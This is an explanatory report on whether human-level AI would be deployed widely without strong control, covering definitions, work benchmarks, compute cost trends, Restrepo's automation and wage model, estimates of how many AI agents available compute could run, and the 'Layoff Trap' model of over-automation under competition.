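# Why human-level AI would probably be deployed widely, and what strong control over deployment would change

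## The claim and its terms

Human-level AI means artificial intelligence (AI) systems that can do most economically important tasks about as well as the people now paid to do them. Several companies say they intend to build such systems, but researchers disagree about when, or whether, they will succeed. This report examines the claim that if they do, then unless something strong prevented it, firms, hospitals and ministries would use the systems widely, more or less by default, because of financial incentives and competition.

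The claim is that human-level AI would probably be deployed widely if three conditions hold: someone has built a system that can do the work, buyers and sellers both expect to gain from its use, and no strong barrier prevents that use. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) opens a much longer argument similarly, moving from the feasibility of powerful AI to strong incentives to build and deploy it.

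Let C stand for the capability, I for incentives that favour use, and N for the absence of strong control. If the three together are enough to bring about wide deployment, then

P(wide deployment | C) ≥ P(I | C) × P(N | C, I)

where the upright bar means "given". Someone who puts 90% on the incentives and 80% on the absence of control has to accept at least 72% for wide deployment. The chance that anyone builds human-level AI in the first place, P(C), appears nowhere on the right-hand side. So a person who thinks it is sixty years off can accept the claim, and a person who expects it in 2028 can reject it, perhaps because they expect governments to step in hard.

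### What counts as human-level

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company now relies on the idea less, judging by its 2026 statement of principles, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) compared with the charter, but the definition's terms are still useful to examine. "Outperform" is a higher bar than "match". "Highly autonomous" adds that the system works without a person at every step, which a capable system might not be able to do. "Most" is more lenient, since a system could meet the definition and still be very bad at a third of all paid work. The wording also leaves open whether plumbing and nursing count.

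*AGI*, a briefing from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares rival definitions and adopts a stricter one: AI that automates nearly all non-physical work to an expert standard, including complex projects that run for months. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, by the economist Anton Korinek (2024), uses a still stricter definition, systems that can perform any cognitive work a human can. It separately assumes that robots will soon handle physical work too.

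The choice matters a good deal for what follows, and Korinek's algebra makes it easy to see why. He writes the output of an industrial economy as

Y = A F(K, L)

where A is technology, K is capital such as factories and tools, and L is human labour. With AGI and capable robots this becomes

Y = A F(K, L + M)

where M is machines, in the form of AI computing power and robots. The plus sign does the work. It makes a unit of machine labour a perfect substitute for a unit of human labour, so that no task needs a person. Anyone still involved is there because the law requires it, or the customer likes it, or the boss does.

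The plus sign doesn't hold under OpenAI's "most", because some tasks still need people and the AI's output has to wait for them. A law firm might draft a contract in a minute with AI, then wait a week for the partner who has to meet the client. Employers would then have good reason to use AI widely and also keep many of their staff. So a claim based on the charter's definition is about AI working alongside people across the economy, while one based on Korinek's is about an economy that could run without them.

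Some of the definitions METR lists are unsuitable here because they presuppose wide deployment. One ties AGI to $100 billion in profits, another to 10% growth in world output. A system could meet either threshold only if people were already using it on a vast scale, so "AGI would be widely deployed" would be true by definition. Even METR's own verb, "automates", has this problem slightly, since it can suggest that the system is already in use. Human-level AI has to be defined by what systems *can* do, so that what people do with them remains an open question.

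### What "widely deployed" can mean

AI can be available without being widely used. Korinek treats deployment across the economy as a separate indicator from research breakthroughs and product releases. He gives the example of his own profession, economics, where doctoral students and assistant professors had taken up generative AI heavily while older economists lagged, though both groups could buy the same products.

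Uptake may also be slow because the systems cannot really do the work. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun et al., 2026), a benchmark paper, observes that strong test results have not led to economically meaningful deployment in many professions. It attributes this to the tests, which seldom measure sustained performance on real workflows. If that diagnosis is right, part of what looks like reluctance to use AI is missing capability, and the conditional claim has not yet been tested.

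"Widely deployed" can mean three things. It can refer to reach, meaning how many firms and offices use an AI system, and for how many kinds of task. It can refer to the volume of work AI does, which is naturally measured by the automation rate, the share of a firm's tasks done by AI instead of by people. Or it can refer to delegated authority, meaning the decisions the system may take without a person approving each one.

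Suppose a hospital buys an AI system to write up consultations. Within a year every ward uses it, and it drafts several thousand notes a week. Its reach is wide and its volume is high, but it has almost no authority, because a doctor reads and signs every note. The hospital then has it read scans and propose diagnoses, which adds one kind of task and some volume. On paper it still has no authority, though a radiologist who confirms 150 proposals in a shift is probably not thinking each one through from scratch. Finally, the hospital lets the system choose the drug and dose in routine cases and send the order straight to the pharmacy, with a doctor on call for unusual ones. The number of wards using AI hasn't changed since the first year, but the system now orders routine treatment without a doctor approving each order.

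A system can also have a lot of authority and almost no reach, for example if it adjusts insulin pumps on a single ward with nobody checking each adjustment.

Surveys of use mostly measure reach. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the adoption of generative AI at close to 53% of the population, but that figure doesn't measure how much work the systems do or what they are allowed to decide. Authority has to be judged from how particular products behave. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, Astra can ask the user a question while working in the coding tool Codex and keep working in the meantime. If no answer comes, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate, but waits for the user on consequential decisions. Its authority is therefore limited, and the limit depends on the model's own judgement of which decisions are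 consequential.

### Deployment, control and the counterfactual

Deployment means putting an AI system to real work, whether for outside customers or inside the company that built it. A developer that keeps a model off the market but uses it to write the company's own software has still deployed it. A ban on sales would not prevent this internal use.

Open weights are the opposite case. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine its behaviour. A developer that publishes them lets anyone with suitable hardware run and alter the model, and cannot later withdraw them. A company that keeps the weights on servers it controls can limit who uses the model and what it does. OpenAI, for example, gave Astra to a limited set of organisations first and planned to open it to paying subscribers over the following days. The version it launched refuses advanced cybersecurity requests,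 such as writing a working attack on a software flaw.

Strong control over deployment means enforced, lasting rules or agreements that bind every capable supplier and make people use AI much less than they would choose to. Nothing described so far meets that definition. OpenAI, for example, set terms for one model and could change them. If a rule leaves out one capable supplier, the hospital can buy from that supplier, and if the rule lasts only six months, the hospital can wait. Even a permanent rule that binds every supplier doesn't qualify if it barely reduces use, as with a safety test that every model passes within two weeks.

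That last point is about the counterfactual, the course events would have taken without the rule. The effect of control at a given date is

effect = U₀ − U₁

where U₀ is the use that would have occurred anyway and U₁ is the use that occurs under the restriction. The tempting mistake is to replace U₀ with everything the technology could do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI could handle 80 of every 100 scans at the hospital. Old software, nervous insurers and doctors' habits would have kept actual use to 30. A regulator then sets a ceiling of 10. The ceiling has removed 20 scans from AI, not 70. Had the regulator chosen a ceiling of 40, it would have removed none.

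The answer also changes over time. Ten years later, the hospital has replaced its software and the insurers are less worried, so AI would read 70 scans without a rule. The ceiling of 40, which once had no effect, now reduces use by 30 scans. Low use in the early years of a restriction is therefore poor evidence that the restriction works, and a rule that seems pointless may reduce use later. Nobody observes U₀ once a rule is in force, so it has to be estimated from places without the rule or from earlier technologies.

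### How near current systems are

How close AI seems to human level on paid professional work depends heavily on the test. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals built the tasks from real work products, and other experts compare the AI's attempt with a human's. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the best result in February 2026 was 74% wins or ties, on tasks that take a professional about seven hours. A table in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* later gave that model 84.9% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 80.3%. If this test represented the whole economy, these scores would suggest that human-level AI had already arrived.

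The Remote Labor Index (RLI) gives a very different impression. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs took 240 finished projects from freelancers on Upwork and gave the same briefs and files to AI agents, which are AI systems that work through a job in many steps with software tools. Human evaluators then judged whether a reasonable client would accept each result as at least as good as the freelancer's. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. At launch the best agent passed on 2.5% of them. By late October 2026 Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%, a difference of one project. The makers call this score an "automation rate", but it is a test result and doesn't show that any firm has automated the work.

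The best systems fail about four in five RLI projects but match or beat the professional on more than four in five GDPval tasks. Neither figure estimates how much of the economy's work AI could do. GDPval overstates what models can do because each prompt comes with everything needed, and the model gets one attempt with no client to question and no company policy to respect. Brand and Burnham also found that about 5% of its tasks assume a date now past, so a model asked for a forecast can look up what happened. RLI is biased in both directions. Its projects had to be ones that evaluators could judge by eye or ear, so it leans towards video, 3D design and audio, where current models are weak. But it also leaves out physical labour, direct dealings with clients and work whose results take months to show, which together make up a large part of what people are paid for.

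Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores on such tests would mean workers handing over pieces of their jobs and checking the results, as programmers already do, rather than AI doing the jobs from end to end. That seems right for tests of this design. Checking the results also takes real work. On one RLI brief, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was a malformed lump. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that an AI judge, tried in place of human ones, passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, while human judges passed it on 6.25%.

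The newer tests fall somewhere in between. OpenAI reports that its own model, Astra, scored 59.3% on *Agents' Last Exam*, a set of long professional tasks that Sun's team developed with more than 250 industry experts. It also reports a score of 41.4% on AutomationBench, another test of professional work, up from 18.1% for its previous model.

METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It is based on the assumption that work that takes people longer is harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety accepts this for fields such as coding but found that it doesn't hold on RLI, where success rates stayed flat or even rose slightly as projects got longer. For example, models still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a professional can do quickly, but they can produce in minutes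 some digital art that takes a person hours. So even if a model has a horizon of many hours on software tasks, we can't assume that it can do any job of that length.

It is clearer that AI is moving toward human level than how far it still has to go. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based tasks, and found that AI mostly improves continuously and across the board, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. If that also holds outside text, human-level AI won't arrive on a particular day, and employers will face the choice about deployment one task at a time, as some already do. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours of work. Those clients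 were hiring on the same marketplace that supplied the RLI projects, most of which the best agents still fail.

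## When AI work costs less than human work

An employer who faces the choice about AI one task at a time will usually start with the cost. If an AI system can do the task acceptably, using it saves money when

p × a + m < w

where p is the price of a unit of compute (the processing capacity needed to train and run AI systems), a is the number of units the task takes, m is the cost of checking the result and fitting it into the rest of the firm's work, and w is what a person would cost for the same task.

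For example, an accountant paid $50 an hour might take an hour to prepare a tax return. If an AI system could prepare it using $8 of compute, and a colleague spent $12 worth of time checking it, the total cost would be $20, a saving of $30. The price of compute could more than quadruple before the saving disappeared. But even if compute were free, checking would still cost $12, so using AI would not save money if the firm could get the return done by hand for $10.

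The example assumes that the AI gets the return right. Suppose instead that it fails half the time, and that the colleague notices each failure and has the accountant do the job. The average cost is then $8 + $12 + half of $50, or $45, which is still $5 less than using only the accountant. The firm breaks even at a success rate of 40%, which is the $20 cost of trying the AI divided by the accountant's $50. So a cheap system can be worth using even if it fails slightly more often than it succeeds, provided that failures are easy to spot. But a 3% chance of an undetected mistake costing $1,000 adds $30 to the average cost, which cancels the firm's entire saving in the original example.

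### Why AI work tends to get cheaper

A developer pays to train a model only once. If it spends $5 billion on a model that does 10 billion tasks (invented figures), training adds 50 cents to the cost of each task. The developer can then run a copy of the model on more chips without training it again, whereas every new accountant needs as many years of education as the last. The chips can also run all week, or 168 hours, while a full-time employee works about 40. This spreads their purchase price over about four times as many hours as a 40-hour week would.

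Running the model is different, since every task uses additional compute. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks this cost will be a lasting economic burden, because developers now get better results partly by letting models compute for longer on each task. The research organisation Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls rapidly, so the burden may not last. Both views can be right if new abilities are expensive at first and then become cheap. Estimates of how soon they become cheap vary widely.

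### How fast prices are falling

Suppliers usually charge by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. Epoch AI found that the per-token price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the milestones it tracked, the price fell by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The steepest drops were recent, so they might not continue.

But an employer pays for the whole task, which costs the price per token times the number of tokens. Models that reason at length before answering can use a lot of tokens. If the price per token halves while the number of tokens triples, the task costs 50% more.

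Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore collected the prices of running whole benchmarks. They found that the price of a given score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, while the price of running the newest models rises 3- to 18-fold. Luke Emberson and David Roodman reported a similar result in September 2026. They tracked the lowest cost of reaching each level of performance on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill, and found that it fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

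Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates a much slower decline, of about 40% a year per token between January 2025 and July 2026, with a wide 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Zhu estimated each model's capability from thousands of benchmark scores, then used a regression to find how posted prices changed at constant capability. The average posted price rose slightly over the period. The decline at constant capability came entirely from suppliers releasing more capable models at prices close to those of the old ones. Half of the decline occurred in February and September 2025, and Zhu found no decline from January to July 2026.

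Zhu's data don't establish whether the price per completed task has fallen or risen, because the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all the earlier months. The first version of the paper reported a per-task result, but Zhu withdrew it in the November 2026 version. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's frontier of cheapest options, so they can't test the 13-fold figure, as Zhu acknowledges. It would be wrong to cite the paper as evidence that tasks aren't getting cheaper.

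Still, 13-fold a year and 40% a year are very far apart, partly because the studies track different things. Emberson and Roodman roughly tracked the cheapest model that is good enough, which an employer can pick, while Zhu's main index covers everything on sale. But Zhu also looked at the cheapest listings above two capability thresholds, and their per-token prices fell by only about 37% and 57% a year. The periods also differ, since Emberson and Roodman's series begins in 2023.

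Leaked benchmark questions could also affect all these studies. If questions get into training data, newer models score higher than their ability warrants, and the cost of a given score falls faster than the cost of the ability. Zhu checked the ten benchmarks that tie the capability scale together. Six of the nine that could be tested behaved differently for models from different years, which is consistent with leakage but could have other causes. Without those six, the estimated decline drops to between 29% and 32% a year, depending on the statistical method. The faster figures above seem to be the better guide to the cheap end of the market for tasks that resemble test questions. It is unclear how well they apply to messier paid work.

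Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provides more direct evidence on longer tasks. It examined whether the growth in METR's time horizons depends on increasingly expensive runs. It fitted separate curves to the chance that a model completes a task and the chance that a successful run stays within a budget, using budgets from 1/4 down to 1/32 of what a person would cost. On tasks of the length they complete half the time, frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as a human, and that share hasn't risen as the tasks have grown longer.

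At 3% of the cost of human labor, the compute for an hour of $50 work costs $1.50. Cutting that price by another 90% would save $1.35, about as much as shortening the checking by a minute and a half. The dispute over price trends hardly matters for tasks like these, because the employer's decision depends on the checking cost and the failure rate. The trends matter for work that AI can do but that is still very expensive to run.

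### What happens to wages and prices when AI does most things

The cost rule takes the wage and the price of compute as given. That's fine for one firm, but both would change if AI systems moved into most kinds of work. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo, who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, models where they would end up. Restrepo assumes that for every kind of work, some finite amount of compute can replace a person, and that the economy's stock of compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit.

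The first premise is stronger than human-level AI as defined here, which covers only most tasks. The premise includes physical work, on the assumption that computers can direct machines, and work that seems to need a human touch. Restrepo's example is an AI therapist that is available at any hour and uses enormous amounts of compute. He doubts many people would insist on a human instead. Such a system might be far too expensive to use, but the premise only requires that it be possible.

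For each kind of work, the quantity done is

X = L + Q / α

where L is human labour, Q is the compute assigned to that work, and α is the compute it takes to replace one unit of labour. This is Korinek's plus sign again, applied to each kind of work separately.

Restrepo then divides work into two types. For the economy to grow without limit, either the quantity of bottleneck work or its value must also grow without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, logistics and maintaining infrastructure. The quantity of supplementary work can stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows, and its price won't rise without limit. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality and judicial work as examples, and adds that the work of academic economists may belong here too.

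His main result is that AI eventually takes on all bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work to themselves.

### Why comparative advantage doesn't keep AI out

This seems to conflict with the economic principle of comparative advantage. David Ricardo showed in the nineteenth century that two countries can both gain from trade if each concentrates on what it does relatively well, even if one is better at everything. By analogy, AI should do the work where its lead over people is greatest, and people should do the rest.

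A small hypothetical economy shows where the analogy fails. It needs food and repairs in equal amounts, and a unit of one is useless without a unit of the other. Each of its 100 workers can produce one unit of either in a day, so without AI they make 50 pairs a day, each consisting of one unit of food and one repair. An AI system needs 1 unit of compute for a unit of food and 4 for a repair, so people have the comparative advantage in repairs.

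With 100 units of compute, Ricardo's advice works. AI produces 100 units of food and people do 100 repairs, which makes 100 pairs. If compute grows to 1,000 units and AI still produces only food, the economy has 1,000 units of food but only 100 repairs, so 900 units of food go to waste. The economy does better with 280 units of compute on food and 720 on repairs. AI then does 180 repairs and people still do 100, for a total of 280 pairs.

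People still do repairs in this economy because that's where they save the most compute. Comparative advantage determines which job they do, but it doesn't stop AI from doing that job too. Restrepo points out that Ricardo's two-country example only implies that at least one country specialises. A large enough country produces both goods and sets their relative price, and AI has the role of that country in an economy with abundant compute.

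The same example shows what happens to wages. A pair takes 5 units of compute to make, and a worker who does a repair frees up 4. So each worker adds four fifths of a pair a day, and in a competitive market that is the wage. When all work is a bottleneck and people share one set of skills, Restrepo's equation for output reduces to

Y = A (Q + c H)

where A is the output from one unit of compute, c is the compute needed to replace a worker in the most compute-hungry job that worker can do, and H is the number of workers. Each worker earns A × c. Here A is one fifth, c is 4 and H is 100, which gives the 280 pairs. If compute grows to 10,000 units, output rises to 2,080 pairs while total wages stay at 80. The workers' share of income falls from 29% to under 4%.

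In terms of the cost rule, the wage has settled at p × a, the compute cost of replacing the worker. The model has no checking cost, so m is zero. The workers are better off than before AI, when they earned half a pair each. Restrepo proves that total wages can't be lower than they were without AI, as long as compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If they did fall lower, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI and go on producing as they used to.

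Supplementary work can also stay human because people do it for less than the compute to replace them would cost. Suppose the economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of live theatre, and that replacing an actor convincingly would take a huge amount of compute. If plenty of people want to act, their wages stay below the cost of that compute, and they keep their jobs because the chips are worth more elsewhere. If their wages rose above that cost, AI would replace them, so the cost of compute also caps their pay. Supplementary jobs that take little compute to automate lack this protection, because even a low wage could exceed the compute cost.

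How soon AI replaces human work once it is capable of doing so depends on what is scarce. If compute is plentiful and good algorithms are the constraint, firms use AI for a task as soon as it becomes feasible, and the wages of the people who did that task can drop suddenly. If compute is the constraint, each group of workers loses its tasks to AI gradually, starting with those that need the least compute. Wide deployment of human-level AI is easy to expect in the first case, but in the second, the capability could exist for years before there were enough chips to use it everywhere.

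### The reply to Restrepo

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question several of these assumptions in *Discussion*, a published response. They doubt that compute can replace people in every kind of work. In sport, for example, spectators care about human struggle and achievement, which a faster robot doesn't provide. But they also show that output in the model can still grow without limit as long as AI can do some set of tasks that is sufficient for growth. This supports the claim about wide deployment, because it means that AI could spread through the rest of the economy even if some jobs remain permanently human.

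Their point about other scarce inputs is a stronger objection. Restrepo assumes constant returns, so that doubling compute and labour doubles output. If each repair in the example also took a kilogram of some rare metal, the supply of metal would limit the number of repairs however much compute there was. The guarantee about wages would weaken too, because the zone without AI would have to compete with AI firms for the metal. Restrepo accepts this, but argues that AI would also help expand the supply of inputs such as land and energy. Thompson and colleagues also cite evidence that richer consumers shift towards healthcare, education and entertainment, whereas Restrepo assumes that people keep buying everything in the same proportions as they get richer.

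They are also less confident that workers gain. Restrepo compares full automation with none, but today's workers start from partial automation, and wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. Lower wages would matter a lot to the workers affected, but wouldn't give their employers a reason to use less AI.

The most important disagreement for deployment is about compute. Restrepo assumes that the supply keeps growing. Thompson and colleagues point out that the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. The graphics chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Better algorithms have compensated for a great deal, improving language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have. If chips and algorithms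 both stopped improving, any increase in computing power would require a proportional increase in spending.

They add that many tasks would currently cost orders of magnitude more with AI than with people. They cite a 2024 study by Svanberg and colleagues of tasks that computer vision systems could already do. It found that human labour would remain cheaper for decades, even if automation costs halved every year.

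Whether that finding applies to language models depends heavily on the price trends above. If AI costs 1,000 times as much as a person for some task, and its cost halves every year, it will match the person's cost in about ten years. At Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold annual fall, that would take less than three years, and at Zhu's 40% annual fall, more than thirteen. The objection is a good one against expecting every feasible task to go to AI at once, but it's weaker for the many tasks where compute already costs a few per cent of the wage.

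### How many AI workers could existing compute run?

Restrepo cites estimates of 10²¹ operations per second for the peak capacity of the world economy's computers and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. By these estimates, the computers could match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Matching the world's working-age population of about 5 billion would take at least 50,000 times as much compute, so very wide deployment looks impossible for a long time.

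But the capacity estimate dates from early 2023. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If it had grown at that pace since early 2023, it would now be about 30 times larger, enough for some 30,000 to 3 million brains. This crude extrapolation suggests that newer chips alone don't make much difference.

Estimates of how many AI workers a given amount of compute could run depend heavily on how the compute needed per worker is measured. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, Epoch AI, 2025) estimated that OpenAI's compute alone could run tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. Repeating the calculation on the assumption that each worker needs as much compute as a brain, at 10¹⁵ operations per second, gave only about 100,000 workers, around 500 times fewer than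 the main estimate. But a brain's processing rate is a poor guide to how much compute an AI system needs for a piece of work, just as a horse's energy use is little help in predicting how much petrol a tractor needs.

In October 2026, Jason Li estimated how many AI agents the whole industry could run at once. He started from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory on AI chips, which has to hold both the model and the text each agent is working on. He combined this with tests of how many users a chip can serve and the cost of an hour of agent work. According to Epoch AI's summary, the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million frontier agents at the same time, or billions of agents using efficient open models.

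Agents can work around the clock, so if an hour of agent time is worth an hour of human time, this amounts to between 140 and 720 million full-time workers, or 3% to 14% of the world's working-age population. That assumption is very uncertain, because an agent may finish in ten minutes what takes a person an hour, or it may fail and waste the hour. There are also jobs that today's agents can't do at any price, and an agent that could do every job might need more compute. If it needed ten times as much, the range would fall to between 14 and 72 million. Developers will also keep some of the chips for training.

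Holden Karnofsky reached a similar number by a different method in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes in 2022. He assumed that training the first human-level system would take 10³⁰ operations and that running a copy would take 10¹⁴ per second. The training compute would then be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year each. He estimated that this many copies would equal 5–10% of the working-age population.

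Karnofsky's figure can't confirm Li's, because he was imagining human-level AI around 2036. Doing 10³⁰ operations in a year takes about 3 × 10²² per second, some 30 times the capacity that Restrepo cites for the whole economy. The number of copies depends on training taking vastly more compute than running, so it would shrink if human-level systems had to compute for a long time on each task. *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, an article in Inference Magazine, also doubts that a developer would turn its training chips over to running millions of copies. That seems a fair objection, since the developer would probably want many of the chips to train the next model. But running the copies may not take all of them. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, the leading company uses just 6% of its compute to run about a million copies at the end of 2027, each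 thinking 50 times as fast as a human.

Scarce compute limits how much work AI does far more than it limits how many people use it. If Li's 33 to 171 million agents were shared equally, every person of working age would get between about ten and fifty minutes of agent time a day. Nearly every office could have some agent time, but people would still do most of the work.

In practice, buyers would bid up the price of compute until only the most valuable uses were worth paying for, so the agents would not be shared out equally. They would do the tasks that save the most money per unit of compute, or (w − m) / a. Suppose a legal opinion costs $200 from a lawyer (w), needs $40 of checking if AI writes it (m) and takes 10 units of compute (a), which saves $16 per unit. A transcript that costs $20 from a typist, needs $2 of checking and takes 1 unit saves $18. If compute costs $17 a unit, firms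 will use AI for the transcript and keep paying the lawyer, even though the AI could do both. They will use AI for the legal opinion once compute falls below $16 a unit.

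## Competition between firms

Under the cost rule, a firm uses AI because it saves money. But competition may also lead a firm to adopt AI when it would prefer that the technology had never appeared. Suppose two bookkeeping companies each charge $100 for monthly accounts that cost $95 to prepare. One adopts AI, cuts its cost to $70 and lowers its price to $85. The other can match that price and lose $10 on every customer, or stay at $100 and lose its customers. Once it adopts AI too, the two compete until both charge, say, $75. Each again earns $5 a customer, minus what it spent on the new system, so both would have preferred to carry on as before. Their customers pay $25 less.

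In the meantime the cheaper company earns $15 a customer, which it can spend on expanding. Investors will also prefer it to a rival that is making losses, so the slower company may struggle to raise the money to catch up.

In this account, prices fall because the work costs less to do, so nothing suggests that firms use AI too much. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) make the more unusual argument that competing firms automate more than is good for the firms themselves, because the workers they lay off are also customers.

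### How the Layoff Trap works

In the June 2026 version of the model, N identical firms sell the same product, and each chooses its automation rate. For each task a firm automates, one worker loses their job and the firm saves s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, so integrating AI gets harder as they automate more, at a pace set by the friction k.

Each layoff also removes some spending from the sector:

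l = b (1 − r) w

where b is the share of income that workers spend on the sector's product, r is the share of lost wages that they recover through new jobs or benefits, and w is the wage. For example, with a wage of $100, workers who spend half their income in the sector and a recovery of 40%, l is $30. If AI does the task for $40, s is $60.

All the firms sell at one market price, so each receives an equal share of total spending. With ten firms, a layoff costs the sector $30 in sales, but the firm responsible loses only $3. Its profit per task, compared with a world where nobody automates, is

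profit = s x − l X − (k/2) x²

where x is its own automation rate and X is the average across all firms. Its own rate makes up 1/N of that average. Automating slightly more therefore adds s − l/N − kx to its profit, and it stops when this reaches zero:

x = (s − l/N) / k

If the firms set a common rate to maximise their joint profit, they would count the whole of l:

x = (s − l) / k

With k at 100, each firm automates (60 − 3)/100, or 57%, of its tasks, but joint profit is highest when each automates (60 − 30)/100, or 30%.

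The profits show why nobody stops at 30%. They are in dollars per task, relative to no automation:

| | Nine rivals automate 30% | Nine rivals automate 57% |
|---|---|---|
| The firm automates 30% | +4.50 | −2.79 |
| The firm automates 57% | +8.15 | +0.86 |

Going to 57% earns a firm about $3.65 more whatever the others do, so it is a dominant strategy. No firm has a reason to act differently, even though each can foresee the result. In this example the firms end up 86 cents better off than without AI, but they give up about four fifths of the possible gain. Workers' income per task falls from $100 to $66, compared with $82 under the joint choice.

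A monopolist stops automating at 30% because it has no rivals to share the lost sales and so counts the full $30. Two firms would each automate 45%, and a thousand would each automate just under 60%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect the worst over-automation in fragmented industries, but half of the maximum gap appears with the second firm, and firms beyond the tenth add little.

They also argue that better AI widens the gap, though this depends on how it improves. If AI becomes cheaper and s rises to $80, firms automate 77% and the joint optimum rises to 50%, so the gap is still 27 points. But if each automated task also yields more output, a firm that automates more than its rivals has more to sell and can gain market share. Suppose firms initially take in $120 per task and AI produces 10% more than a worker. Each firm then automates about 65%, while the joint optimum stays at 30%, because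 the firms can't all gain market share and customers have no more money to spend than before. But prices fall, so customers get more for each dollar. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that people could be better off overall even as the gap widens.

### Why a pact to hold back fails

The ten firms could agree to stop at 30%, but each would gain $3.65 per task by breaking the agreement. An agreement among only five of them would achieve less, because those five would take into account only half of the lost sales and automate 45%, while the other five would stay at 57%. Firms also can't easily see how much of a rival's work AI does, so they would struggle to enforce any agreement.

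Bargaining with the workers doesn't solve the problem either. Generous severance pay makes layoffs more expensive and keeps some spending in the sector, but $27 of each $30 in lost sales falls on the nine other firms, which have no part in those talks. (A tax of $27 per automated task would bring every firm back to 30%.)

Real firms compete year after year, so they could punish a rival that breaks a pact by automating more themselves. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that automation is expensive to reverse, so punishment comes too late to undo the breach. That is plausible, but their model doesn't show it because it covers only a single period. A pact among three large firms that can monitor each other's headcount seems less hopeless than one among three hundred.

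*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) presents a rival model in which restraint looks easier. A firm can give its staff AI tools or replace them. Keeping staff is the better choice when demand is strong. When demand is weak, the firm prefers automation because it avoids paying staff through slack months and can break even on fewer sales. Widespread automation itself weakens demand, so the economy can settle into a state where people work with AI and demand is high, or one where firms have automated and demand is low.

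A firm in the high-demand state has no reason to leave it, so firms don't need an agreement to stay there. But improvements in AI that runs unattended can push firms into the automated state even while the high-demand state, which is better, is still possible. AI is widely deployed in both states, but the automation rate differs.

### Does the lost demand come back?

The gap between the firms' choice of 57% and the joint optimum of 30% exists only because l is positive. If displaced workers recovered all their lost income, l would be zero and both would be 60%. If their new jobs paid 20% more than the old ones, l would be −$10. In the model, each firm would then automate too little, choosing 61% when 70% would be best for all of them, because most of the extra spending would go to its rivals.

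Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think incomplete recovery is much more likely, since research on past layoffs found large, lasting losses for the people affected. But demand depends on total wage income, including the wages of people who never lost a job, so those losses are not quite the right measure. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* describes how earlier technologies caused displaced workers hardship, while new industries often gave people entering the workforce better opportunities than before.

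Korinek argues, in remarks quoted by Fortune (2026), that if developers succeed in building AGI, it won't be another Industrial Revolution. He has a point, because new industries replace lost wages only if they hire people, and human-level AI could do much of the new work too.

Owners could also make up for the lost demand by spending their profits. In the basic model, they spend nothing in the sector. If they spent half of their profits there, each firm would still automate about 55%, because that spending is also spread across all ten firms. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) reports simulations in which demand effects offset most of the exposed workers' loss, although concentrated share ownership limits how much of AI's profits is spent on consumption. This suggests that the gap is smaller than in the basic model but does not disappear.

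Owners may spend the money on yachts instead of groceries, which would move demand between industries without eliminating it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a maker of everyday goods can't quickly switch its factories, brand and staff to luxury products. This defends their result for mass-market firms but narrows the claim from the whole economy to those firms.

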